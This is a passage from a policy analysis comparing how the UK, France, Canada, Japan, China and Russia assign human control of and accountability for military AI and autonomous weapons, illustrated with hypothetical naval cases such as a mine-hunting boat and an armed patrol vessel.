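| Design | An analysis of hazards, and a division of tasks between sailors and software that leaves no "accountability gap" |
| Data | Separate sonar recordings for training, testing and independent verification, with a record of where each came from |
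| Testing | Proof that the software works across the expected seabeds and depths, including at their limits, and behaves safely outside them |
| Handover | The new RAISO's acceptance of the risk, and working lines of accountability in the organisation that receives the boat |
| Use | Monitoring of the software's performance and of the waters it is working in |
| Update | New tests of both the old and the new behaviour |

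The team also needs a standard for acceptable performance. Where existing performance is acceptable, the directive allows the team to show that the software is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. For example, the Navy might lay 100 dummy mines, 80 on sand and 20 among rocks. An experienced crew finds 76 on the sand and 18 among the rocks, 94 in total. The software finds all 80 on the sand but only 15 among the rocks, 95 in total. The software passes, although it misses a quarter of the mines among the rocks, compared with a tenth for the crew. When the team hands over the software, it must also report known weaknesses like this one, which matter far more to a commander than the total.

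The directive allows for the possibility that nobody can explain why the software dismissed a particular mine, and relies on testing to show how well the system performs overall. This approach is sensible for deciding whether to buy the boat, but it makes the test and handover records much more important after an accident.

The handover is from Defence Equipment and Support, the agency that buys the boat, to the Royal Navy. The agency's RAISO must make sure that the Navy has proper accountability in place, and the Navy's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using the software. This resembles the Australian handover, except that a RAISO is responsible for AI across a whole organisation and may know little about sonar, so the quality of the Navy RAISO's decision depends on the project team's summary.

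### When the commander needs the boat elsewhere

The Navy has approved the boat for sandy estuaries. During a crisis, a task group commander has two days to clear a rocky strait for tankers, and the boat is the only mine-hunter nearby. The alternative, a crewed ship, would arrive a day late and take about 40 sailors into the minefield.

The directive requires the limits of the boat's approval to be clear to its users. When the context of use changes, someone must review how people control the system and who is accountable. The directive does not say who would do this in two days. The RAISO must ensure that people identify and manage the risks of trading off ethics against military needs, but is not responsible for deploying the boat. An assessment of AI software may also have to consider the rules of engagement, but the directive does not explain how a commander's authority over a mission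 fits with an official's authority over the software.

In practice the commander would probably decide, and she might be right to take the risk, because forty sailors are safer if she sends the boat. If she knows the boat performs poorly among rocks, she can slow the search, have the crew examine every contact there, and warn the tanker companies that some danger remains. If she ignores the limit and a tanker hits a mine, she is the obvious person to hold responsible.

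If the test report recorded the weakness but nobody told her about it, the project's senior responsible owner should have to explain why. If the Navy had no procedure for telling commanders about such limits, the RAISO should have to explain that. Like the Australian policy, the directive sets no penalties.

The directive requires the Navy to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. But if the Navy withdrew the boat, the tankers would have to wait or sail through an uncleared strait. The directive would be more useful at sea if it named the officer who may order the halt and the officer who may lift it.

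### Why there is no fixed rule on human control

The UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on meaningful human control, which it says people can exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". By this it means that people must be involved wherever the legal obligations of their role require it, whether in development, testing or use.

Suppose the mine-hunting boat gets a companion craft that places explosive charges beside mines. Far from shore, an officer might confirm that no divers or submarines are nearby and then let the software destroy everything it classifies as a mine. In a harbour where divers are working, she might have to approve each charge, because a mistake by the same machine and software could do much more harm there.

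The ministry refuses to list which systems are acceptable because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, regardless of what it does. A rule that a person must approve every shot would be a serious problem for a warship whose missile defences have seconds to fire, and as the Vincennes case showed, human approval doesn't guarantee a good decision. But a fixed rule has one large advantage, which is that an operator ordered to break it knows the order is wrong. Under the ministry's approach, she may find it hard to object that her involvement is no longer appropriate to the context.

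Computer Weekly reported that Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group's director, Chris Cole, argued that faster targeting erodes human oversight and accountability and will lead to more civilian casualties. The charge of vagueness has some force, because the policy is nearly circular. Under it, human involvement is appropriate if it achieves meaningful control, which people exercise through appropriate involvement. But the directive requires each team to set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable in every agreed context of use. The group's complaint is still fair for outsiders, who usually can't check that document as someone inside the ministry can.

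### What Parliament wanted

The House of Lords special committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The committee shared the ministry's aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible, but found that practice had fallen short of it. It wanted the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life.

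The UK government declined to define autonomous weapons, partly because it thought a narrow definition would soon be out of date. *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* also describes work with allies to ensure that illegal, unsafe or unethical uses of military AI are "identified, attributed and held to account". The government was right that definitions go out of date, and the American arguments over what counts as a specific target group show how much can depend on one phrase. But without a definition, it is difficult for Parliament to ask how many autonomous weapons Britain has or who approved them.

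The House of Commons Defence Committee raised concerns that the ministry was adopting AI too slowly and did not have enough skilled people. All 17 organisations that had appointed RAISOs by October 2025, including the Royal Navy, the Submarine Delivery Agency and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, found it hard to get enough qualified people, according to the ministry's own report on the RAISOs. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and the ministry described its progress as being at a "formative stage".

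The report is weak evidence that the arrangement works, because it summarises what the organisations wrote about themselves. The ministry published no figures on how many systems received each risk rating, or how many it refused or withdrew. One example of a RAISO stopping a doubtful project would be more convincing than the report's statement that governance matches the level of AI activity. The full statements go to the second permanent secretary, so officials can question a RAISO, but MPs would have to ask for the evidence.

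Project teams also now have more guidance. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a Defence AI Centre handbook, organised by the stages of a system's life, that shows how the ministry expects teams to design AI and gather evidence about it.

### A fleet with fewer crews

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "hybrid" Royal Navy, in which uncrewed vessels work alongside crewed warships and submarines. One of the main plans, Atlantic Bastion, would combine these vessels with underwater sensors to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Defence Investment Plan that followed in 2026 sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems across the armed forces by 2030. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence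 has opened an Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon to develop and test drones with industry. The ministry has also set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to the front line faster.

AI is coming to the crewed ships as well. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, which the group believes is the first published list of British programmes for AI in warfighting, names two from the Royal Navy, Startle and SyCoiEA. Startle alerts a warship's crew to possible air threats, and SyCoiEA recommends weapons to use against them. Crews using either system would be in a position like that of the officers on the Vincennes, who had to decide quickly from other people's reports. Two of the directive's provisions could help: the team should identify alternative sources of information where software advises an operator, and an expert should check the output where the decision is risky. But both are recommendations,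 and a crew under missile attack has no time to call an expert.

Responsibility becomes harder to divide when the Navy's software depends on other services. The review also announced a Digital Targeting Web, which aims to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces, according to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology describes it as a series of interconnected systems, led jointly by Cyber and Specialist Operations Command and the group that manages procurement, with the first elements due in 2026. Suppose an Army drone detects a boat, a program run by the joint command classifies it as hostile, and a frigate fires. Each of the three organisations has its own RAISO, who may have properly assessed that organisation's part.

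The directive requires teams to consider failures that spread from one system to another, and each RAISO must have ways to capture risks from other organisations' projects. But the directive does not make anyone the owner of the overall risk from the combined systems. The natural candidate is the senior responsible owner of the Digital Targeting Web, provided that this person can refuse to connect a system that the owner of another part considers safe.

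### The 2026 argument over who chooses targets

In late May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British officials were considering whether machines might sometimes choose targets without human approval. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described this as possibly lifting requirements that people always choose targets. *Βρετανία* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries will not accept the same limits. He said that some British missile systems can already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, warned that such a change could put considerable pressure on existing legal frameworks.

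Carns also said that his position did not conflict with government policy and that Britain would keep strict rules on autonomous weapons. He was right about the policy, because neither the 2022 policy nor the directive requires a person to choose each target. The policy requires human involvement in identifying, selecting and attacking targets, but only as far as the context makes it appropriate. An officer could set an area, a time limit and a type of target, and officials could decide that this was enough human involvement.

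So the ministry could let machines choose more targets without changing its published policy, and Parliament might learn of it only afterwards. The approval process offers some protection, because a weapon that selects and attacks ships or people itself ought to be rated a severe or critical risk. The second permanent secretary or a minister would then have to approve it, and Parliament would at least know whom to question. This protection is lost if the project team assumes that its safeguards will work and rates the remaining risk as moderate, as in the case of the mine-hunting boat.

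The government does not appear to have settled the question since. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer, and John Healey was succeeded as defence secretary by Dan Jarvis and then Wes Streeting. Cole and Wilkinson report that Burnham signed an agreement with Ukraine on 24 August that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy on 22 September. They want the new government to add safeguards such as mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. The directive already requires testing, so openness is probably more urgent.

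Both partnerships will give the RAISOs more work. When Britain uses AI or data from abroad, the RAISO must be satisfied, directly or through delegated staff, that it complies with British policy, and the ministry must document where the training data came from. For Ukrainian data, somebody would also have to show that recordings from one kind of drone and battlefield are suitable for a Royal Navy vessel with different sensors. American software may be harder to assess if the supplier keeps its methods secret. Cole and Wilkinson describe fears in Westminster of a "kill switch" that could disable equipment Britain depends on. If a kill switch disabled a commander's mine-hunting software, she would still be responsible for the ships waiting to enter the strait.

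## How France, Canada and Japan organise control of military AI

France, Canada and Japan control military AI in different ways. France refuses one type of weapon and keeps the others under command. It worries even more than Britain about depending on American software, and is building its own. Canada has a strategy for building the offices, skills and rules that its forces lack. Japan examines a weapons project before development starts and can cancel it.

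### The weapons France rejects

In January 2020 the French armed forces minister set up an ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, to advise political and military leaders. The minister appoints its 18 members, who include generals, lawyers, engineers and a neurologist. The committee's opinions are not binding. When it delivered its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the ministry promised to study the opinion before responding, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. But the ministry said it condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons.

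The committee distinguishes two classes of lethal weapon, which it calls SALA and SALIA after their French initials. A SALA is fully autonomous. It can change its own operating rules beyond the limits originally set for it and decide to act without commanders assessing the situation. A SALIA is partly autonomous. It may identify, classify and engage targets, but only after commanders have assessed the situation and given it those tasks for a limited time and area. It must also have safeguards against commanders giving up their duties to assess and report on the situation.

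Many SALIA would count as autonomous weapons elsewhere. The hypothetical American patrol vessel, which hunts boats of a listed class, is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. In France it would probably be a SALIA, because an officer sets the area, time and class, and the software cannot change them. France's refusal of "fully autonomous" weapons therefore covers fewer weapons than the phrase suggests. The committee had in mind something much closer to Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, which decides for itself to bomb surrendering soldiers.

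The committee gives four reasons for rejecting SALA:

- They would break the chain of command.
- They would violate a constitutional principle that the French state must be able to dispose freely of its armed forces.
- Nobody could be sure that they would comply with IHL.
- They would conflict with the military ethics of French soldiers, including honour, dignity, restraint in the use of force and humanity.

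The first two reasons would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong target, because a government does not fully control a force that can rewrite its own orders. The committee opposes making, exporting or using SALA, but it wants France to continue research on autonomy, partly so that French forces can defend themselves if an enemy uses such weapons.

#### What commanders must do

The committee wants commanders to set an objective, limits of time and space, other constraints and rules of engagement for each SALIA mission. Only the chain of command may change the objective or cancel the mission, and it must explicitly approve any new limits, however urgent the situation. One SALIA must not give another a mission that exceeds the original limits. Under these rules, an armed vehicle could not have taken a detour beyond its limit after its message to the commander failed, as the fictional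 Australian ambulance vehicle did.

The committee also argues that design features or certified procedures must guarantee the difference between the two classes, so that it does not depend only on people using a weapon properly. This requirement is stricter than the American approach, in which new orders can move the same vessel from one class to the other.

Software that learns at sea is a harder case. The committee recommends defining when a weapon may learn during a mission and use what it has learned. Suppose the patrol vessel's software changes how it identifies enemy boats, while its area and time limit stay the same. If that counts as changing its rules beyond the limits set for it, the vessel may be a SALA, which France would refuse to use. If it doesn't, a commander may send out a vessel whose targets she can no longer predict.

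The committee recommends a formal chain of responsibility, from the first definition of a weapon to its use, so that each person's responsibility is clear if something fails. It also recommends clearly certifying the critical functions so that an inspection is possible after an incident. A commander may change a weapon's mission, but changing the conditions it can work in requires a separate technical and operational process. The recommendations do not cover who would carry out the inspection or what would happen to anyone found at fault.

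#### Decision-support software

The 2021 opinion deliberately left out software that only supports decisions. The committee's later *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* covers this software and recommends defining the responsibilities of everyone involved, including manufacturers, programmers, supervisors and the annotators who label training data. Few other defence policies mention annotators, although a mislabelled fishing boat may lead to a mistaken attack years later.

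The committee also wants the forces to treat doubt about software as legitimate. An officer may reject the software's proposal because of her experience, intuition or a conversation with her staff, and if she is unsure she should check where possible. This is more useful than a general warning against over-reliance, because an officer who delays a strike to check a target can cite it. But in the same opinion the committee calls for tools that offer reliable "reflex solutions" when a commander is overloaded, for example during a mass attack, which is when she is least likely to notice a bad solution.

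France deals with updates to weapons better than Australia does. The committee explains that French officials can repeat the legal review of a weapon already in service whenever a technical change or new doctrine could undermine the earlier conclusion. This still depends on someone recognising when a small software update could have that effect.

### France's AI agency and national independence

The minister signed the ministry's AI strategy as an instruction on 18 January 2024, so, unlike the committee's opinions, it binds the armed forces and the ministry's departments. The strategy is meant to speed up the use of AI. On 1 May 2024 the ministry created an agency, AMIAD, to give France sovereign control of the technology. Before that, the services had run scattered projects according to their own interests, as LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*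 (2026) reports.

One of the systems AMIAD has presented is called Oreille d'or ("golden ear"), the French Navy's nickname for its acoustic analysts. The software sorts large quantities of underwater recordings and directs the analysts to the sounds that deserve attention. As with the Bluebottle's filter, the risk is that the software discards the sound of a faint submarine and no analyst hears it. An inquiry should therefore start with how AMIAD and the Navy had tested the discarded sounds.

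The ministry signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI in December 2025, and AMIAD manages it. The agreement covers all the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Navy's hydrographic service. Mistral's models will run on French infrastructure. Clubic's *Le Français Mistral AI signe un accord majeur et historique* (2026) quotes the ministry as wanting "sovereign control" of its tools. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions among the models' uses.

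A larger project, Arcadia, is meant to be the French alternative to Maven, the American targeting software. Boursorama's *IA de défense* describes a command system that combines data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources with applications for tasks such as logistics and targeting. Small servers aboard ships will keep working when the link to headquarters fails. The ministry showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026. Lausson (2026) reports in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* that it will enter service at the end of 2027 at the earliest. The first version will offer messaging and file sharing, and targeting will be added later.

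Independence would help with responsibility because no foreign supplier could withdraw the software during an operation, and French investigators could examine the data and models without asking another government. But Mistral is still a private company, and the agreement's details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restricts military uses as Anthropic tried to do.

A French system can involve as many people as an American one. The ministry's digital office runs Arcadia, AMIAD develops AI, companies write applications, and operational staff decide what to use them for. Any of them could be the source of a wrong target. France's procurement agency is rewriting contract clauses to require open systems that can take AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). This should make it easier to replace a poor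 supplier, but it will also create more combinations of software that nobody has tested together, a problem that reportedly contributed to the American drone-boat accidents of 2025.

### Canada's plan to build an institution

Canada's military AI strategy concluded that neither the defence department nor the armed forces was "positioned to adopt and take advantage of AI", according to CBC's *New DND strategy warns Canadian military's approach to artificial intelligence 'fragmented'*. Different commands were running separate initiatives with little coordination.

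Canada's Department of National Defence (2024) wrote an AI strategy for itself and the Canadian Armed Forces. According to the *Foreword from the Deputy Minister and the Chief of the Defence Staff*, the strategy is meant to provide "vision and direction" for AI and automated decision systems, and to make their use safe, responsible and ethical. It divides the work into five lines of effort: fielding AI, managing change, ethics and safety, training, and partnerships. Global News' *Canada plans to use AI in military* (2024) reported that Bill Blair, then defence minister, said Canada wanted "AI-enabled" forces by 2030.

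Two people lead Canadian defence, and both signed the strategy. The deputy minister runs the civilian department, which buys equipment, and the chief of the defence staff commands the forces that use it. With this division, it could easily be unclear who is responsible for a failure. If an uncrewed vessel performed poorly in fog, the department might say it had delivered what the forces requested, while the forces might say nobody had told them about the vessel's limitations.

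According to Griffiths (2024) in the Canadian Naval Review, the strategy also includes plans for a centre to explore and experiment with AI, like those in the United States, Britain and Australia. Such a centre could collect test results and spread good practice. It would become responsible for a system's safety only if it had the power to reject the system, which experimental centres do not usually have.

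*Strategic Alignment*, a chapter of the Department of National Defence's strategy, says that the strategy fits Canadian and international law and government-wide AI policies, and that staff should implement it together with the department's data strategy. The strategy is not a law and mainly sets out what the organisation should build, so an officer's particular duties would have to come from the orders and policies that carry it out.

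Blair promised that AI would not replace humans. That promise is weaker than a rule about who is accountable for AI, because a person can keep their job and still have no real influence over what the software does. CBC also reported that some technology and civil-society experts had expected the strategy to be clearer about how far Canada was prepared to go.

#### Predicting failures on warships

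The strategy's naval example is machine learning that predicts system failures on Royal Canadian Navy ships. Rules on autonomous weapons do not cover such software. Suppose it predicts that a frigate's generator will last three more months, so the engineering officer postpones an overhaul, and the generator fails in a storm. The captain would answer for the ship, and the engineering officer would have to explain why she relied on the prediction.

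A central office is particularly useful in such a case, because one failed generator is weak evidence that the software is bad. If six frigates use the same software and three lose generators that it had rated as sound, an office that receives all the reports could notice the problem before any single captain does. To act on it, the office would also need the authority to withdraw the software.

By August 2025 the Canadian discussion had moved on to putting the strategy into practice. Salt (2025), in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence*, called the strategy ambitious and wrote about an Ottawa conference on the move "From Implementation to Innovation". This shows interest but doesn't show that working controls exist. The 2030 target gives the department time to build them, but the forces can start using new software much sooner than a large organisation can learn to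 supervise it.

### Japan's checks before development

Japan's Defence Ministry issued its first policy on AI in July 2024 and followed it on 6 June 2025 with a guideline for developing equipment. When he announced the guideline, the defence minister, Gen Nakatani, linked the use of AI to new ways of warfare and Japan's rapidly declining population, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025). Japan Today's *Japan sets guidelines for expansion of AI-controlled defense systems* reported that he wanted the guideline to reduce the risks of AI while keeping its benefits, and to let companies know what to expect.

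Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) sets out three steps:

1. Officials sort the system by risk. If the AI's output does not affect any function with destructive capability, the system is low-risk and the project office assesses it itself. Other systems go to the second step.
2. Before the project begins, a meeting that includes legal experts reviews the concept. The weapon must be usable in accordance with international and Japanese law, and must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. If the concept fails, the ministry cancels the project. If it passes, the system becomes a high-risk project.
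3. Specialists in AI from inside the ministry carry out a technical review, with outside experts if necessary. They return to the project at several milestones, such as design approval and the start of testing.

The power to cancel is the guideline's best feature, because a weapon is much easier to stop before anyone has spent money building it. But the guideline does not name the official who chairs the review meeting, and it leaves detailed procedures to separate rules. It also prescribes cancellation only for a failed legal and policy review. A prototype that failed the technical review in its fourth year would presumably go back to its engineers, and the guideline does not specify when the ministry should give up.

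The main reviewers all work for Japan's defence ministry or sit on its panels, and the project they review belongs to the same ministry. Jiji Press' *Objectivity Seen as Key to Screening AI Weapons* (2025) identifies this as a key difficulty. It adds that the checks depend on how much companies disclose about AI that they regard as their intellectual property. The Japan News' *Japan Govt Unveils Guidelines for Managing AI-Incorporated Defense Systems* (2025) reports that the ministry plans to ask companies for their algorithms but has not yet agreed the details with them.

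#### How much human involvement is enough

The guideline requires an "appropriate level of human judgment" and a responsible chain of command, much like the American directive. It is less clear about what it forbids. If it forbids only weapons that operate completely without human involvement, Japan could develop the patrol vessel, because an officer chooses its area and the class of boat. But The Japan News describes the forbidden weapons as those in which no human takes part in selecting targets or deciding which to attack. If that means individual targets, the ministry would have to cancel the vessel.

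The technical review covers responsibility more precisely. Reviewers check whether the design defines the operator's role and responsibility, and whether somebody in the development organisation, including its companies, has the job of accounting for how engineers built the system. An investigator could therefore start with a named engineer or manager, which few other countries' rules make possible.

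Reviewers must also check for measures against over-reliance on the software. The guideline suggests one possible tool, a nine-question American survey that measures how much people trust a system. The survey would show whether operators feel they understand the system's limits, but not how many of its mistakes they would catch.

#### The combat support vessel

*The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists two naval programmes. The ministry scheduled development of the first, a long-endurance uncrewed underwater vehicle, for fiscal years 2019 to 2024, a period that ended in March 2025, before the guideline existed. The second, an uncrewed combat support vessel, is scheduled for fiscal years 2024 to 2030. It also started before the guideline, and for such projects the ministry decides case by case how to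 apply the rules, taking account of how far the work has progressed.

If the vessel's AI identifies targets for missiles, it falls into the high-risk class. If a version carries no weapons and uses AI only to navigate, the project office can do its own assessment of the software. That version could still hit a trawler, a risk that would be covered by the British approach, which rates systems by the harm they could do.

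The guideline also defines AI as machine learning, so these reviews would not cover an autonomous weapon that follows hand-written rules, although ordinary law would still apply to it. Such software can also contribute to killing the wrong people, as the older Aegis and Patriot systems show.

#### The new policy of November 2026

The guideline suggests that units try out prototypes and take over managing the risks once the developers have checked them sufficiently, but it sets no rules for later operations. Japan has since partly filled this gap. On 27 November 2026 the ministry replaced its 2024 policy with a Defence AI Vision, which declares that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*. The earlier policy had required only human involvement. The Vision explicitly applies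 the law to operational deployment as well as research, and tells staff not to accept AI recommendations blindly.

Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said the ministry would not hesitate to revise a two-year-old policy because the field is moving so fast, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026). Like France, Japan wants to avoid depending too heavily on one supplier. It also intends to keep its own command structures when it shares AI-generated information with allies, according to UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*, which cites The Japan Times.

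The new wording is stronger, but "humans" is no more specific than Australia's "Human Command". The 2025 guideline requires developers to define the operator's responsibilities. The Vision would do more for accountability if the Self-Defense Forces also had to name the officer responsible for each system in service.

### One faulty update in three navies

The three designs differ most in who has to act and when:

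| | France | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Speed up the use of AI under French control | Direct safe, responsible and ethical adoption of AI | Manage risks in development and give companies predictable rules |
| Lead office | AMIAD for AI; the ethics committee advises | The deputy minister and the chief of the defence staff | The Defence Ministry and its review meetings |
| Binding force | The minister's instruction binds the forces; the committee's opinions do not | A departmental strategy, not a law | A ministry guideline that project teams should follow |
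| Human role | Commanders set each mission's limits and approve changes | AI will not replace humans, according to the minister | People exercise appropriate judgment in a responsible chain of command |
| Failures | The committee recommends error reports and inspections | Work on ethics, safety and trust | Cancellation at the concept stage; safety mechanisms and repairs later |

Suppose all three navies buy the same armed uncrewed vessel, which attacks landing craft inside an area that an officer chooses. Two years later, an update makes the vessel mistake small ferries for landing craft, and it sinks a ferry.

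The French ban would not have kept the vessel out of service, because the vessel's software could not change its own limits. A new legal review might have caught the problem if somebody had recognised that the update was important enough to need one. The commander could show that she had set proper limits, so investigators would turn to whoever released the update. They could easily identify that person only if the ministry had followed the committee's advice to formalise the chain of responsibility.

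In Japan, investigators would probably have the best record of how the original vessel worked and who had accounted for its design. But the reviewers had approved an earlier version of the software, and the guideline's last milestone came before the vessel entered service. The Vision would make clear that a human was responsible, but not whether that was the maintainer, the commander or the official who accepted the update.

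The Canadian strategy covers the vessel's whole life, so its rules would apply whatever the vessel's type or age. It would be harder to identify who should have stopped the update. If the AI centre had only advised, the deputy minister's staff had bought the software and a naval unit had installed it, each could have done its own work properly without anyone being responsible for testing the result.

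The French and Japanese safeguards would be even less useful for the software that predicts generator failures. The French ban does not apply because the software is not a lethal weapon, and a Japanese project office could assess it alone because it does not affect a destructive function. Canada's broader strategy covers it directly, and a ship that loses power in a storm may need that protection as much as a ferry does.

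## What China and Russia state about command of military AI

China and Russia both say that people must control autonomous weapons and take responsibility for using them. China would ban a very small class of such weapons. Russia opposes any new ban, but it is more specific than China about which official answers for a weapon's use. Most of the public evidence consists of papers that the two governments wrote for diplomats, which explain principles at length but rarely mention the offices and procedures that would put them into practice.

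### The weapons China would ban

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the government submitted to the expert group in Geneva, divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
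- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggests a treaty, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers, to ban weapons with all five characteristics. The table applies these criteria to the hypothetical American patrol vessel and to Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, which bombs a column of surrendering soldiers.

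| Criterion | Patrol vessel | Sparrow's aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Perhaps, if the radio link fails | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No, an operator can stop it while the link works, and the mission ends after 72 hours | Unclear |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it attacks one class of boat | No, it picks its victims for a reason |
| Evolution | No, if the Navy has frozen the software | Probably |

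China's ban would cover neither machine. The aircraft is the more striking omission, because a pilot who deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers would be committing a war crime. The aircraft falls outside the ban because it selects its targets rather than killing indiscriminately. The French ethics committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon doesn't require indiscriminate killing, so it would probably include the aircraft.

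The fourth criterion also makes the ban largely redundant, because international law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A machine that kills regardless of its target is a clear example. A treaty might still discourage research on such machines, though few commanders would want to deploy one near their own troops.

The wording leaves some room for a broader ban. China writes that the characteristics are "not limited to" these five, and that weapons with all of them "clearly" carry significant humanitarian risks. A diplomat could argue that a weapon with only four is also unacceptable, though another could use the same wording to add a sixth condition and narrow the ban. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that China kept the requirement to meet all five throughout the 2025 talks. China supports a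 binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature", which means after states have agreed on definitions and scope.

China's conditions for acceptable weapons look much stricter. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, comply with IHL, and allow people to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, these conditions would exclude the patrol vessel whenever it loses its radio link. The vessel would then be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and China proposes no third class. It lets each country choose its own measures "based on their own national situation", so a government could treat a time limit set before departure as enough control.

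The Lieber Institute concludes that China's position is closer to having a human on the loop than to requiring a person to approve each target. The institute also says China insists on meaningful human control, but the 2022 paper uses only the phrase "human control". That phrase commits China to less because it doesn't require anyone to understand a weapon well enough to answer for its effects.

China would leave out reconnaissance drones and other systems that use autonomy outside the "killing chain", because it says they raise no humanitarian concerns. But its paper includes observation in that chain, and the strike on the Minab school shows how serious the consequences of faulty intelligence can be.

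### Human control under the Party

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls on countries to treat humans as "the final subject of responsibility", establish an accountability mechanism for AI and train operators. It also warns against the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences. The ministry's 2025 submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, proposes testing AI according to its level of risk, with different rules for different levels.

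Both documents are written as advice to all countries. They show what China thinks armed forces should do, but they aren't evidence that Chinese naval officers must follow a particular procedure before sending out an uncrewed vessel.

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the latest arms-control white paper from China's State Council Information Office, contains slightly more about China's own forces. It says the government strengthens education in military ethics and "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism". That wording doesn't make clear whether the system or the mechanism exists yet. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, interprets the white paper as an attempt to shape new security rules, which may explain why it gives more detail about China's diplomacy than about its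 military.

The white paper also justifies human control as a way "to prevent unauthorized actions". China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), serve the Communist Party, which commands them through the Central Military Commission. A machine that attacks without orders would weaken the Party's control of force as well as endanger civilians, so the leadership has a strong motive to keep autonomous weapons under human control.

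An attack can be unlawful even when the weapon follows orders. If a commander orders an uncrewed vessel to sink every boat in a fishing ground, the attack is authorised. Preventing unauthorised actions is therefore a more reliable way to preserve the chain of command than to protect the fishermen.

The PLA's structure could also make it harder to name one responsible officer. A political commissar usually shares leadership of a unit with its military commander. China's papers on military AI do not explain how the two would divide responsibility for an autonomous weapon, though internal orders may well settle this.

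Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" war, in which armed forces use AI throughout, from gathering information to attacking. The white paper confirms that China is moving in this direction. It says the country "advances its military intelligence", which in context means AI, not spying.

Outside official doctrine, a 2020 paper on China and military AI from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, describes autonomous engagement as "usually the last option" because weapons of that time had little intelligence. It predicts that autonomy will grow as sensors and algorithms improve, and argues that in some areas, such as cyberspace, people will have to rely on machines to fight each other. AI has improved greatly since 2020, so if the PLA is cautious mainly because the technology is weak, its caution may not last.

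### The official Russia holds responsible

Russia is clearer than China about who is responsible for an attack. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia places responsibility for using an AI weapon on "the official who assigns a mission for them and orders their use". It says this official should understand how the weapon works, decide whether using it is feasible, and plan its use. It adds that developers and manufacturers are also responsible under international law for their own decisions.

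Russia's rule is more useful to an investigator than Australia's "Human Command" or Japan's reference to "humans". If the patrol vessel were Russian and sank a fishing boat, the inquiry would start with the officer who sent it into those waters. But the rule doesn't resolve Sparrow's objection that she may take the blame for a choice the machine made. If the testers hid a fault from her, she would also lack the knowledge Russia expects of her, and the submission doesn't explain how responsibility would then shift.

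Russia is much less specific about control. Russia (2026), in a paper from June, argues that states should decide the forms of human control for themselves and that these need not involve direct control of the weapon. Its examples include:

- limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of the operation;
- the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time;
- tests in a real operating environment;
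- the use of trained operators;
- a reliable design that tolerates faults;
- control of how factories make the weapon and how the forces dispose of it.

Many of these measures also appear in Australia's "system of control". A commander who limits an uncrewed vessel to open ocean for six hours has real influence over what it can hit. Careful manufacturing and disposal are valuable for quality control, but they give her no say in an attack. Russia doesn't specify how many of these measures a weapon needs.

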